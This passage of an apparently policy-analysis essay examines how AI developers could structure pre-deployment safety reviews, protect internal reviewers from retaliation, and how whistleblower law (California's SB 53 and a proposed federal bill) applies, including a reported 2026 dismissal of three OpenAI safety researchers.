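A time-limited halt caps the harm a false alarm can do, so reviewers should find it easier to use than a refusal. It can also apply automatically, so that nobody has to accuse colleagues of building something dangerous to get time for tests. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait between finishing an advanced model and using it for research that improves later models. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the same step.

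The difficulty is choosing how long to delay a launch. Axios reports that Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, argued that developers need "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. A policy could combine the two by requiring a wait of at least 30 days and letting the reviewer ask the board for an extension if the model still fails its tests.

Requiring written reasons would take little time or effort, since the chief executive could write to the board within a day. In the invented example, an honest chief executive would have to admit that the launch saves the company money by exposing other people to a larger expected loss. Few executives would want to sign such a letter, and they could write something vaguer, so the rule should also require them to give their own estimate of the risk and say who would bear the harm. The letter would most influence directors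 who are not allowed to consider profit, as OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require for safety decisions.

A default of no, which blocks a deployment until reviewers approve it, is the strongest of the four designs. Hospital review boards already work this way. The design needs a quick appeal, because a company cannot wait indefinitely for a reviewer who is ill, overworked or indecisive. If the board committee must rule on appeals within a week, the company can correct a mistaken refusal without letting silence count as approval.

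Disclosure works by making an override more expensive. At a risk of 1 per cent, launching costs Alder's developer an expected $50 million, while waiting costs $200 million. News of the override would therefore change the company's decision only if it cost more than $150 million in lost trust and business. That is plausible for a well-known company and less so for one whose customers care mainly about price. Attackers could also learn of the flaw from immediate publication, so it would be safer to notify a regulator confidentially and publish after the repair.

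For a company that will not accept an absolute veto, the best rule is probably to block a deployment unless the reviewer approves it or the board overrules the reviewer after a quick written appeal. If the board does so, the company would have to notify a regulator. This is close to Rule B. The chief executive could still get the deployment approved, but would have to persuade board members who had already seen the reviewer's objection.

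### Keeping reviewers able to object

All of these designs depend on reviewers who can object without putting their jobs at risk. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry from head of preparedness to a job on AI reasoning. The company said he would still work on core AI safety, and there is no public evidence that he had opposed a launch. But the case shows how easily an employer can move a senior reviewer. Alder's developer could allow only its board committee to remove the head of safety, and require the committee to give written reasons. A single long term would also help, because a reviewer who cannot be reappointed has no need to please the person who makes the appointment in order to win another term.

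Reviewers also need money and computing power. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that the team had been "struggling for compute" even though OpenAI had promised it 20 per cent of the company's total. The Safety and Security Committee has no known staff of its own. A company can make such shortages less likely by fixing the reviewers' budget a year ahead and letting only the board cut it.

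Access to evidence matters just as much. A reviewer who sees only the project's summary may not know there is anything to object to. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic already works with some. Internal reviewers should have at least as much access, including the right to test early versions of a model without first asking its developers.

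Finally, a company has to protect reviewers from retaliation. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (version of 12 January 2026) forbids punishing anyone for raising a concern in good faith, even in subtle ways such as isolating them. Employees can report anonymously through the company's Integrity Line. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed developers for its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI pointed to a public policy, while xAI and Anthropic said that theirs were not public.

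Under the policy, OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than misconduct reports. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and may decide that the right people are already dealing with it, or pass it to senior leaders, the SAG or the SSC. This process "is not considered a formal investigation" and has no deadline under the policy. It also doesn't pause a launch, so an employee who reported Alder's flaw ten days beforehand might not get an answer until after the release.

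Employees may go to public authorities without telling OpenAI, but the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Some rule like this is necessary, because a leak could expose customers' data or help an attacker. However, it creates a difficulty for staff who work with outside evaluators such as METR, which is not a public authority. An employee who shares too much with METR may lack the protection they would have if they reported to the attorney general. In 2024, current and former employees of AI companies asked for an approved, anonymous way to raise concerns with independent organisations as well as regulators, according to TechRepublic.

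### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, whom the press identified as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three safety researchers it fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", The Standard reports. The company later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Global News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

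The researchers dispute this:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, without details or anything in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
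- Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.
- Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had been unable to get the IT staff to remove it.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute on this evidence. On 11 September Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he could say so, which suggests the company tolerated at least some open criticism. But OpenAI has not published details of the alleged breaches, perhaps because they involve confidential material. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employer can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

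The effect on other reviewers doesn't depend entirely on OpenAI's motive, because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe. Common Dreams' *Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers* reports that Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation. An OpenAI research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators. Clear written rules about what staff may share would reassure employees more than the memo does.

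### What whistleblower law protects

Reviewers need legal protection from retaliation because a company's own promise may be hard to enforce. AIWI, which advises AI whistleblowers, warns that internal policies generally don't give employees rights they can enforce in court, and that standard US employment contracts let managers dismiss people at will.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors at least every quarter.

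The act makes it easier to prove why the employer acted, which is the hardest part of a retaliation case. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule could help Korbak if his internal warnings met the act's definition of a danger. Conversations with METR would be harder to protect, because the act's list of recipients does not include private evaluators.

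SB 53 also leaves out many lesser dangers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Concerns like hers may be serious without involving the mass deaths or billion-dollar damage that SB 53 treats as catastrophic, although other employment laws might apply.

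Federal law has a wider gap. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers are not illegal, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also cover reports that a company had failed to respond appropriately to a specific danger. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

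Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that another proposal, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require twice-yearly audits of the largest developers but override state laws on AI model development for three years. It is unclear whether the override would cover SB 53's protections for employees.
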